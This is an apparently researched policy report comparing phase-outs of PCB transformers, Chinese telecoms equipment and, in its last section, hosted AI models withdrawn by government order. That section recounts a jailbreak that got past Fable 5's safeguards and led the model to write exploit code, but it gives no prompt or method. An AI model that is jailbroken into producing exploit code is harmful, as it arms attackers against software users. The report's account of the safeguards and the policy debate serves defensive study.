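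The Czech and American estimates are uncertain. The Czech estimate assumes that owners met the EU's 2010 deadline, and in the worst case 17% of the PCBs could remain. The American register does not record concentrations, so the American estimate assumes that every transformer registered before 2000 was full of concentrated PCB liquid. The Toronto result is more reliable because the drop from 455 sites to 7 does not depend on assumptions about concentration. The drop followed Canada's 2008 rules, which set end-of-use dates with a particular focus on places such as schools and hospitals. In 2015, inspectors visited 44 Canadian companies that were due to remove and destroy their PCB equipment and found 89% compliance.

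Without an end date, the number of registered American transformers fell by about 1.5% a year, about as slowly as the number of transferable machine guns. At that rate, the number of transformers would take about 45 years to halve.

### How inspectors find a contaminated transformer

The search usually starts with a power company's purchase and maintenance records, which show where each transformer is and how old it is. An inspector then checks the transformer's nameplate, which normally gives the maker, serial number and year, and often the type of liquid inside. But the nameplate doesn't show whether the liquid was contaminated later. Maintenance crews introduced PCBs into some mineral-oil transformers by servicing them with contaminated fluid, according to the EPRI Journal (2017), the journal of the American power industry's research institute.

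Someone has to test the oil for PCBs. A rapid kit gives an approximate result on the spot, and a laboratory can then check samples that appear to exceed the limit. According to *Making visible the legacy of polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs)* (2025), a report from the UN's training institute, UNITAR, these kits work for a limit of 50 parts per million, which equals the Convention's 0.005%. They are unsuitable where the national limit is as low as 2 parts per million, and water or dirt in the oil can spoil the result.

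After finding PCBs, the owner labels the transformer so that repair crews and firefighters know what is inside. American labels also carry an emergency telephone number for spills. UNITAR recommends fencing off such equipment and checking it about every two weeks.

A register can be incomplete even when the owners are professionals. EPA's *PCB Transformer Database* (2019) lists each owner and site, with the original number of transformers and the number remaining. But EPA's *PCB Transformer Database Headings and Definitions* (2019) states that staff did not enter every registration. Between 1998 and 2018 the register listed 20,130 transformers, while disposal firms reported disposing of more than 180,000. Some of the discarded transformers may have contained too little PCB to need registering, but Melymuk and colleagues conclude that the register is probably still missing many.

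American owners also do not have to tell EPA when they remove a transformer, so the register may include some that no longer exist. This could explain part of the apparent lack of progress. British owners must renew their registration every year, according to NetRegs' business guide *Polychlorinated biphenyls*, so out-of-date entries are easier to spot.

Better searching can make a country's stock appear to grow. In Czechia, the recorded weight of contaminated material rose from 3,000 tonnes in 2005 to 6,100 tonnes in 2016, while the estimated amount of pure PCBs fell sharply. Officials had started to count small items, companies had declared equipment they had not reported before, and inspectors had found more abandoned communist-era factories.

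### Small capacitors, paint and sealant

Nobody has a list of the small PCB capacitors in old fluorescent lights and household appliances. The Convention's removal goal does not cover capacitors that hold 50 millilitres or less. Under the 1996 EU directive, member states need only outline how they will collect equipment that is not in their inventories, including most household appliances made before the ban. A small capacitor therefore stays in use until someone throws out the appliance, and its PCBs reach a suitable disposal plant only if a recycler removes the capacitor before the appliance goes to a shredder or landfill. The United States has no inventory of PCB capacitors of any size.

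Paint and sealant are harder still, because they are part of a building or bridge. The Convention only asks governments to try to identify them. *Reviewing the relevance of dioxin and PCB sources for food* finds that regulators often neglect these uses even though they contribute to people's exposure. Paint and sealant make up 37% of the remaining contaminated material in Germany and 39% in Switzerland, two of the few countries that have estimated the amount. In Czechia, PCBs from the paint on a railway bridge contaminated sediment in the river Elbe when the bridge was renovated.

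### Did the world meet the 2025 goal?

The 1.3 million tonnes of pure PCBs have become about 17 million tonnes of contaminated material, partly because manufacturers diluted them and partly because careless handling spread them. The UN Environment Programme estimated that the world had eliminated 17% of this by 2016, at a rate of about 200,000 tonnes a year. To finish by 2028, the world would have had to eliminate about a million tonnes a year after 2016.

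Governments report much lower figures. The Stockholm Convention's *Progress towards PCB Elimination* lists 581,240 tonnes of PCB waste as disposed of by 2020 and another 639,057 tonnes in inventories. Poor reporting probably explains much of the difference. The Convention's secretariat sent a questionnaire to 182 parties, and fewer than 60 replied.

In 2022 Melymuk and colleagues judged that at most 30% of countries were on track to meet the 2028 deadline. Of the 174 parties that had filed reports, 72 had only a partial or preliminary inventory, and another 23 had a complete one but no way to deal with the waste. Only 23 countries were managing their PCBs safely, and all except Kenya, Nepal and Micronesia were rich or highly developed. Some of the reports dated from 2004, so a few countries may have made unrecorded progress.

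The 2025 goal was almost certainly missed, though there is still no official verdict. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), which covers UN environmental talks, wrote at the parties' meeting in April 2025 that both goals "seem out of reach". In December 2025, two weeks before the deadline, the Convention's secretariat described its progress report as still under development, according to Harte's (2025) slides, *Environmentally sound management of remaining PCBs in line with the Stockholm Convention*. Countries were to report in 2026, and the global assessment is due in 2027.

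A country that falls short faces little penalty under the treaty. UNITAR explains that a compliance committee will report on progress and make recommendations.

### Levels in people and wildlife

PCB levels in air, water and short-lived animals dropped quickly after governments restricted production and use in the 1970s and early 1980s, but the decline has since slowed. *Grouping strategies for assessing and managing persistent and mobile substances* reports that PCB emissions fell by more than 60% between 2001 and 2020 and credits the Convention. But levels were already falling before the Convention existed, and a comparison over time cannot separate the effect of removing equipment from the delayed effect of ending production.

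Differences between countries also suggest that early bans helped. *Spatial and temporal trends of the Stockholm Convention POPs in mothers' milk* compares studies of one common PCB. They found less than 50 billionths of a gram per gram of milk fat in Sweden and Norway, but more than 300 in the Czech and Slovak republics. Melymuk and colleagues attribute the high levels to late restrictions, although Czechoslovakia also had its own PCB factory.

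Long-lived animals recover more slowly. *Import, use, and emissions of PCBs in Switzerland from 1930 to 2100* describes very high PCB concentrations in killer whales and dolphins in European waters, and shrinking populations that produce few or no young.

### Why professional owners help, and why poor countries still fell behind

The typical transformer in the American register weighs about 780 kilograms and is wired into a building or power network, so its owner cannot hide it as easily as a rifle. Ownership is also concentrated. One Czech electricity company held more than 14,000 of the country's 21,300 listed items. Power companies employ people to maintain transformers. They also have no attachment to PCBs, because a new transformer does the same job and usually wastes less electricity, whereas a gun owner who thinks a ban is unjust may want to keep the particular gun they own.

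Professional owners still have a reason to cheat if they must pay for disposal. Melymuk and colleagues report that people in Malawi poured the contents of suspect equipment onto the ground before anyone could test it. In the Dominican Republic, owners of transformer workshops repeatedly drained PCB oil from transformers, topped them up with clean oil to get below the legal limit, and sold the contaminated oil to illegal foundries. Informal recyclers in Sri Lanka acquired PCB transformers, and people in Ghana used PCB oil in beauty creams.

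Weak enforcement makes this easier, but many poor countries also lack laboratories, trained staff and disposal plants. Their inventories often cover only the state power company's transformers, which may leave out half of all PCB uses. Even when officials find a contaminated transformer, the company may be unable to replace it without cutting off customers. In Myanmar, 110 of the 119 transformers found to exceed the Convention's limit were still in use, according to *Assessment of Perceptions and Cancer Risks of Workers*.

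Owners in many countries have to pay for disposal, unlike the gun owners whom Australia and New Zealand compensated. PCB manufacturers have contributed only through legal settlements. For poorer countries, the main source of outside money is the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund for environmental projects. It has committed about $450 million to eliminating 88,000 tonnes of PCB material, of which 23,000 tonnes were gone by the time of the 2022 study. That comes to about $5,000 a tonne, including training and education. At that rate, eliminating the more than 10 million tonnes that remain worldwide would cost over $50 billion, although lightly contaminated material should be cheaper to treat.

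Some of the GEF projects have worked. One in Colombia helped eliminate more than 1,000 tonnes of contaminated material, and workers recovered copper and aluminium from the dismantled transformers, according to UNDP's *Eliminating polychlorinated biphenyls* (2025). A newer GEF programme has started with Cameroon, Eswatini, Gabon, Madagascar, Nigeria and Uganda. Countries need an up-to-date inventory to take part, so those that know least about their stock must first pay for a search or find someone else to fund it.

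The GEF mainly covers disposal, so power companies usually need loans or other investment to buy new transformers. The new transformers lose less electricity, which repays some of that cost. Selling carbon credits for the saved energy would add little, because Harte estimates that voluntary carbon prices are about 100 times too low to cover the full investment.

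## Chinese telecoms equipment: banning new purchases and removing what is installed

Huawei and ZTE are Chinese companies that make equipment that carries phone calls and internet traffic. British and American officials fear that China's government could use it to spy on their networks or shut them down. Britain banned operators from buying new Huawei equipment for 5G mobile networks after 2020 and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The United States stopped approving new models in 2022 and is paying small carriers to replace equipment they already have, but the carriers had finished only 42% of these projects by June 2026. As with PCB transformers, the owners are companies that officials can easily find. But network equipment also needs software updates and spare parts, and a government can shorten its working life by restricting them.

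### Britain's removal timetable

In January 2020 the British government decided to limit Huawei's share of 5G networks rather than ban the company. Six months later, after US sanctions cut Huawei off from American chip technology and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the consequences, the government announced the purchase ban and the 2027 deadline. The deadline gave BT and Vodafone more than seven years to remove the equipment. They had warned that they would need at least five, according to ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn*.

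The plan became legally binding in October 2022, when the government sent an order to 35 operators. The UK government's *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003* prohibits operators from using any Huawei 5G equipment they bought after 31 December 2020, so an operator that had ignored the announcement gained nothing by it. Each operator had one week to tell the government what Huawei equipment it was using and planned to use. The order then set deadlines for different parts of the network:

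| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 28 January 2023 | No Huawei equipment in mobile access networks serving sites that matter to national security |
| 31 July 2023 | Huawei limited to 35% of 5G base-station sites and 35% of 5G traffic |
| 31 October 2023 | Huawei limited to 35% of premises on full-fibre and other very fast broadband networks |
| 31 December 2023 | No Huawei equipment performing core functions |
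| 31 December 2025 | No high-speed Huawei transmission equipment in the core |
| 31 December 2027 | No Huawei equipment in 5G networks |

The core is the central part of a network. It identifies customers and directs their traffic, so a fault there can affect everyone. Fibre broadband has a cap but no removal date, because the government considers the risk there more manageable. The definition of a 5G network includes any older 3G and 4G equipment that forms part of it, which makes it harder for operators to avoid the ban by relabelling it.

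The UK government, with the NCSC's agreement, extended two interim deadlines but kept the 2027 one. Operators got until December 2023 to remove Huawei equipment from the core and until October 2023 to meet the fibre cap. The core deadline had been January 2023, but BT said Covid lockdowns had delayed the work and warned that rushing could cause outages, according to Fierce Network's *UK extends deadline to remove Huawei 5G core gear*.

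Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told Parliament in July 2020 that the restrictions would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. Operators pay this themselves, and ISPreview (2022) reports that those who miss a deadline risk fines of up to 10% of turnover or £100,000 a day. Ofcom, the communications regulator, collects compliance information for the government under the *Monitoring direction under s.105Z12 of the Communications Act 2003*. Outsiders have less information, and Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) shows that in March 2026 someone was still asking whether the four largest mobile operators had met each stage.

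### Paying American carriers to replace equipment

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that Congress or a national security agency considers an unacceptable risk. In March 2021 it listed equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and from Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera, which make cameras and two-way radios. Almost every product that emits radio waves needs FCC authorisation before anyone can sell it in the United States. In November 2022 the FCC stopped authorising new models of listed equipment, but it left existing authorisations in place.

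Congress also created a "rip and replace" programme that reimburses carriers for removing, destroying and replacing listed equipment. Almost all of the money goes to carriers that had no more than two million customers when they applied. Australia and New Zealand paid gun owners roughly what their old guns were worth, but a rural carrier that received only the second-hand value of its Huawei antennas could not afford to keep its customers connected. Paying for replacements avoids this problem but costs much more. Officials also have to stop carriers from upgrading their networks at public expense, so they check claims against a price catalogue and compare the capabilities of the new equipment with those of the old.

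Congress underestimated the cost. It appropriated $1.9 billion in 2020, but the approved applications came to $4.98 billion, so the FCC could at first give carriers only about 39.5% of their approved costs (FCC, *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report*, 2026). In December 2024 Congress allowed the FCC to borrow the missing $3.08 billion, which the FCC repaid in September 2026 after auctioning radio frequencies.

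The small carriers had one year from full funding, until 8 May 2026, to finish their projects. By mid-June they had certified 53 of 126 projects (42%) as complete. The FCC had approved about $1.49 billion in claims by late May, 30% of the estimated total cost. Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) compares the 53 with 13 in December 2025, but the 13 seem to be projects that had started their closing paperwork. The outlet's earlier article, *Telecommunications Providers Struggle to Meet May Rip-and-Replace Deadline* (2026), also says that 21% of projects were complete in December. That would be about 26 projects, so the number completed would have doubled in six months.

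A week before the deadline, the FCC gave 26 companies up to six more months. Half of them blamed shortages of equipment and other supplies, and seven blamed slow permits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026). One had to relocate a migratory bird's nest from a pole. Another, in Alaska, had to bring in materials by barge and then helicopter. An industry group said data-centre construction was competing for the same workers. The funding gap probably did more damage than these problems, because for more than two years it left carriers without enough money to finish.

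Inspectors also have to confirm that the old equipment is gone. The FCC proposed a $14,000 penalty for one carrier that refused to let them in. A Utah provider paid $11,000 after admitting that it could not confirm it had properly destroyed its equipment, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. Carriers could lose more under another rule, which lets the FCC reclaim all the money it has paid to a carrier that breaks the programme's rules and does not correct the violation.

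### Drones, routers and models already approved

Until late 2025 the Covered List named particular companies. Congress had told the FCC to add two Chinese drone makers, DJI and Autel, by 22 December 2025 unless security agencies cleared them. Wiley Rein's *FCC Issues Exemptions, Clarifications For Sweeping Prohibition Of Foreign-Made Drones* (2026) reports that a group of government agencies went further and declared all foreign-made drones and their main components a risk. The FCC listed them all. It added foreign-made consumer routers in March 2026, then power inverters and advanced robots in July, according to Mondaq's *The FCC's Covered List*.

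People who already own these products can keep using them. Companies can keep importing and selling any model the FCC authorised before the listing, though a new variant needs a new authorisation, as Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains. This is much looser than the grandfathering of American machine guns, which protected only guns that people already owned. Because the FCC grandfathered designs, a factory can keep making an approved drone and the number in use can keep growing.

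In October 2025 the FCC created a procedure for stopping imports and sales of models it had already approved. It first used the procedure on 26 June 2026, against Huawei and the other companies listed in 2021. The FCC's Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology (2026), which issued the order, agreed with the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, that older models are often functionally identical to the banned new ones. The order covers Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment in general, but it restricts Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera products only for certain purposes, such as policing and the security of government buildings, so a dealer can still sell an approved Hikvision camera to a homeowner.

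The ban took effect on 16 July, ten days earlier than the FCC had first proposed. The FCC argued that a longer wait would encourage importers to flood the market. But it had published the proposal on 27 March, so importers had more than three and a half months to stock up. Dealers received no compensation. One reported holding $500,000 of Hikvision products, and another said all of its revenue came from Hikvision.

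The FCC has since proposed similar bans for some drones. In an August 2026 notice, it targeted Anzu, an American company that makes its drones in Malaysia and that officials suspect of using DJI's technology. DJI's own approved models were still legal to buy and fly in early July, according to DroneXL (2026), although the FCC could use the same procedure against them.

None of these measures requires owners to give anything up. The FCC's rules also let it revoke an authorisation completely, but in these orders and proposals it has only restricted imports and sales. The FCC's assurance that owners can keep using a device applies only while the device "maintains an existing equipment authorization", so revocation would put continued use in doubt. It would be the closest measure to compulsory surrender for equipment outside the reimbursement programme.

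A banned company's parts can also reach the market inside another company's product. Since 13 October 2026 the FCC has refused to authorise devices that contain certain chips from listed companies. Nine days later it blocked a dashboard camera and a video transmitter with chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. Honest manufacturers may struggle to comply, because nobody has a complete list of the subsidiaries covered. Huawei's own 2023 filing left out HiSilicon, according to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026).

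### Ageing the stock by cutting off support

A mobile base station needs software fixes, replacement circuit boards and sometimes an engineer from the manufacturer, whereas a well-kept rifle can fire for decades without its maker's help. A government that restricts this support shortens the equipment's working life without having to send officials to every site.

The British order uses this dependence. Operators may install more Huawei equipment in 5G networks only to maintain what they already have. They may not let Huawei run their networks, though they can still use it for specialist repairs that no other company can do. Since April 2023 they have also had to stop using any 5G equipment once Huawei's support for it, or for any of its components, ends. If support ends in 2025, for example, the operator has to remove the equipment then, two years before the general deadline.

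In the United States, Hytera asked the FCC to exempt equipment used for "spare parts, updates and replacements" from the June ban. The FCC refused, because allowing replacements would "defeat the entire purpose" of the ban. Owners can keep a covered system running, but it will be harder to repair once dealers' stocks are gone.

If a shortage of parts raises the annual loss rate from 3% to 10%, the stock halves in less than seven years instead of about 23. The shortage also counteracts the Gruenspecht effect, because owners who want to keep old units running need parts to repair them. Owners can delay the decline by hoarding parts beforehand or stripping them from retired equipment.

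### The danger of missing patches

Withholding software updates is riskier than withholding circuit boards. When a manufacturer publishes a patch for a flaw in a router, hackers can study the patch to learn how to break into routers that have not received it. British inspectors found poor software engineering in Huawei's products year after year, so its equipment probably needs patches more than most. Blocking updates reduces the risk that Huawei will use one to insert hostile code, but it increases the risk from other attackers.

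Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much faster the equipment disappears. In the example above, raising the loss rate from 3% to 10% cuts total unit-years by only 16% over the first five years, because most of the equipment is still in use. If missing patches make each unit more than about 19% more dangerous, the policy does net harm over those five years. Over twenty years, the danger per unit would have to rise by about 80% to cancel out the benefit. These numbers are illustrative, but one serious unpatched flaw could easily raise the danger by more than 19%. Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers linked to the Chinese state, broke into major American carriers partly through flaws for which manufacturers had already issued patches.

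The British and US governments both still allow patches. British operators can install a Huawei patch after a security evaluation. In an emergency they can install it before the evaluation, but the government has to approve its continued use. The FCC has issued waivers that let manufacturers update approved foreign-made routers until at least 1 March 2027, according to Mondaq, and has proposed making some of them permanent. The waivers protect owners, but they also keep the old equipment useful for longer.

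A better compromise is to restrict spare parts and new features while allowing security patches until a fixed removal date. Britain comes close to this for 5G, because equipment that loses support must be removed. The United States has no removal date for foreign-made routers already in use. If the waivers lapse, many of these routers could stay in use for years without patches, which would leave the country less secure than before.

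### Was the danger great enough to justify the cost?

The British order to remove Huawei's equipment says that China carries out cyberattacks on Britain and can legally compel Chinese companies to help. It also cites Huawei's poor engineering and its large market share, which in 2019 was about 44% in full-fibre broadband and 35% in mobile access networks. None of these reasons is a finding that Huawei had sabotaged a British network. In January 2020 the government thought a cap on Huawei was enough, but in July it ordered full removal, mainly because of American sanctions rather than any change in Huawei's conduct. The sanctions forced Huawei to use chips made with unfamiliar tools, and British inspectors doubted that they could check these chips properly.

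The American evidence is also about what the equipment could do. According to a 2022 CNN report, the FBI had concluded that Huawei equipment on rural cell towers near military bases could intercept and disrupt military communications, including those used for nuclear weapons. It was unclear whether anyone had used it that way. The FBI's conclusion is a good reason to replace equipment near missile bases, but a weaker reason to spend almost $5 billion replacing small carriers' equipment across the country.

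Removing the equipment also leaves attackers other ways into the networks. Salt Typhoon exploited equipment from Western manufacturers, including Cisco, and congressional investigators found further gaps in the federal effort to remove Chinese telecoms risks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks*). Still, a foreign government with influence over a manufacturer could keep access that no patch would close, and might save it for a war, so the absence of an attack so far is only weak evidence that the equipment is safe.

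When a security agency declares a product dangerous, the FCC adds it to the list without re-examining the threat, according to Mondaq's *Tip Of The Spear*. In its June order, the FCC said national security outweighed dealers' financial losses but did not estimate how much harm the ban would prevent. It also noted that no commenter had disputed the security concerns. Hikvision is challenging the procedure behind the order in court, arguing that the FCC exceeded its authority and lacked a basis for acting, according to CNA's *US bans imports of more Chinese technology goods*. In 2024, a federal appeals court largely upheld the FCC's 2022 rules, but those rules applied only to new models.

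The case is weakest for the bans on whole categories of foreign products. The government declared all foreign-made drones a security risk in December 2025, then exempted some within weeks and toys in June. Manufacturers that want approval for other drones must commit to moving production to the United States. That might make future supplies more secure, but it does little to make the current model safer, and it suggests that the government also wants to protect American industry.

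## Hosted AI models: withdrawal by government order

The company that provides a hosted AI model keeps it on servers, and people use it over the internet. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two such models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and their developer, Anthropic, switched both off for every customer the same evening. British phone companies, by comparison, got more than seven years to remove their Huawei equipment. Anthropic kept the two models throughout, and they were available again within three weeks. The European Union has the legal power to recall models. American regulators have made companies delete some models because of how the companies gathered data, not because of what the models could do.

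### Why access can end within hours

A trained AI model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, called its weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Users of a hosted model never receive the weights. They send requests, through an app or their own software, to the provider's servers, which run the model and return answers. If the provider shuts off the service, every user loses the model at once.

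Phasing out hosted models means withdrawing the limited number of copies of the weights held in data centres. The state doesn't need a register of users or an amnesty, because users have nothing to hand in. The danger depends less on the number of copies than on how much people use them. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and all of that lawful use ended in one evening.

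Some copies of a hosted model run on other companies' machines. Customers could also reach Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and many businesses had built it into their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to check whether their suppliers could still send requests to a suspended model. Even so, a regulator has to deal with only a handful of large companies, which is much easier than visiting every base station in a phone network.

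Developers already withdraw old models for commercial reasons. Anthropic normally gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, so they can test a replacement. An emergency order leaves no time for that testing.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from using an ability it still has. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. The company therefore gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, had much stronger safeguards, including automated classifiers set to block many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones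 got through.

Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past some of these safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the government first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when that failed.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire,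 Not Peace Treaty* (2026), on the law firm Spencer Fane's blog. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick's stated reason was a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The official who spoke to Axios said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, which might take a few weeks. But Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

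Anthropic complied but disputed that a narrow jailbreak "should be cause for recalling a commercial model". It argued that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Every model it later tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter.

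The tests are good evidence that the Amazon technique gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. They are weaker evidence that Fable 5 was safe to leave online, because it still had the dangerous abilities that Anthropic restricted in Mythos 5. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of such abilities. The government had reason to worry about that, though the Amazon researchers had not reported a universal jailbreak.

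Access came back in two steps. First, in a letter dated 26 June, Lutnick let listed organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The arrangement was similar to the exemptions that let New Zealand's pest controllers keep banned guns, except that officials could end it without notice.

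On 30 June Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, and Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to report serious jailbreaks quickly.

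The episode was a suspension, not a phase-out. Customers had no transition period, and Anthropic did not have to surrender or delete the weights. In his final letter, quoted by Spencer Fane, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

### What customers lost

Legion, an American legal-software company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It claimed that every day without Fable 5 disrupted its product and operations (Gizmodo, *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable*). The model had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have become heavily dependent on it. An order against a model that hospitals or banks had used for two years would do much more damage.

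Most customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model the same day, whereas owners of banned rifles or telecoms equipment can seldom find a substitute that quickly. But Greenberg Traurig warned that businesses might first need to check a replacement against their data rules and their promises to clients. Some businesses may have been using Fable 5 without realising it, because their software automatically adopted the newest model.

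Spencer Fane, whose lawyers represented Legion, points out that customers' contracts were poorly suited to the withdrawal. Providers commonly give credits for short outages, and customers may be able to cancel after a very long one, but 18 days fell between the two. The firm recommends that contracts specify who bears the cost when a government withdraws a model and how quickly the provider must supply a replacement.

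The federal government had allowed itself much more time earlier in the year. In February 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute over military uses. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, describes the dispute for Congress. Trump gave the Defense Department and some other agencies six months to phase out the products. A legislature that wanted to retire a widely used hosted model could give private customers similar notice. Attackers could also use the model during that time, so notice suits a slowly growing danger better than one officials consider urgent.

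### Whether export law covers a hosted model

The Commerce Department often sends American companies private letters that require a licence for particular exports. Just Security notes that it has done so fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment bound for China. Chips are shipped across a border, whereas a foreign user of Fable 5 receives only the model's answers.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department treated remote use of software as outside export controls if the user received no underlying technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked that power. However, the 2018 export-control law allows interim controls on emerging technologies,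 and Mayer Brown accepts that public reports about the models' hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for concern.

No court has settled the question. Legion dropped its case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A suspension of 18 days can end before a judge hears any argument. The American bump-stock ban, which also rested on a new reading of an old law, lasted five years before the Supreme Court struck it down.

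Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the order at a congressional hearing in July. He said it rested on the government's own assessment of the risk and did not need review by other departments, according to S&P Global (2026). He added that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow its process for new models. That process is officially voluntary. President Trump set it up by executive order ten days before the letter to Anthropic, and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

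### European powers and transition periods

The EU's AI Act gives regulators a clearer basis for withdrawing a model. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, to take steps to comply with the act or reduce a serious risk. It may also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, or to withdraw or recall it. Officials may first hold talks with the provider. A provider that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

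The act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, meaning products built on models, and not for models themselves. Withdrawal stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, much like a sales ban. Recall means getting the system back from the businesses that use it, taking it out of service, or disabling it, which is closer to compulsory surrender. The two have nearly the same effect on a model that runs only on the provider's servers, but the difference matters if the provider has given business customers their own copies.

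The Commission could not enforce its rules on models until 2 August 2026. It began later that month by asking developers about security and outside testing, and asking more than 30 companies for missing information about their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, a spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, describes recall as the AI Act's strongest measure and says the Commission had not publicly raised it over specific incidents before.

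The act also partly grandfathers existing models. Model providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have a transition period, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In the act as adopted in 2024, that period ends on 2 August 2027. By then, providers must have documented the model and published a summary of its training data, among other duties. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks.

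This transition will probably affect few leading models, because developers replace them quickly. A model released in July 2025 will be two years old when the exemption ends, and its provider may already have retired it. Fable 5 never qualified for the exemption. The transition sets a deadline for compliance, not removal, so a provider that meets the rules can keep offering an old model indefinitely.

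### American orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has gone beyond suspension and made companies destroy models. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, after the rule that wrongdoers must give up their profits. The theory is that a company should not keep a model it built with data it had no right to use.

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever and used faces from customers' photos to develop face-recognition technology, which it sold to other businesses. The FTC alleged that it had misled customers about its use of face recognition and had kept photos after people closed their accounts. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, the face data of anyone who had not agreed to its use, and the models and algorithms it had developed with them. It had 90 days to delete the models.

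The second order concerned Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children that belonged to WW, formerly Weight Watchers. The FTC alleged that Kurbo had collected data from children under 13 without properly informing their parents or getting the parents' consent. In 2022 the company agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it.

In both cases the main proof of deletion was a written statement from the company. The FTC could demand records and further reports, and a false statement could lead to penalties, but neither order required an independent inspector to search the company's servers. Compared with New Zealand's gun crushing or the FCC's inspections of carriers, this approach relies more on the company's honesty and its fear of being caught, perhaps through an employee's report.

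The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used face recognition to look for shoplifters. A 2023 order required it to delete the photos and any models it had derived from them, and to tell outside companies that had received the photos or models to delete them too.

The FTC's orders are a limited precedent for removing a dangerous AI model. The FTC was punishing companies for how they had obtained or used personal data, so the same argument would not apply to a model trained on lawful data, however dangerous it was. Deleting a model also does not stop a company from building another. Everalbum, which had renamed itself Paravision, said it had already released a newer face-recognition model that used none of the Ever photos.

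### Emergency halts and voluntary promises

A California government report published on 16 November 2026 proposes letting state officials order an immediate halt to a model. They would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control of the model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The developer could challenge the order in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order when the danger passed, and investigate afterwards. The proposal needs the legislature's approval. It would give developers protections that Anthropic lacked in June, but it is also designed to suspend models, not remove them permanently.

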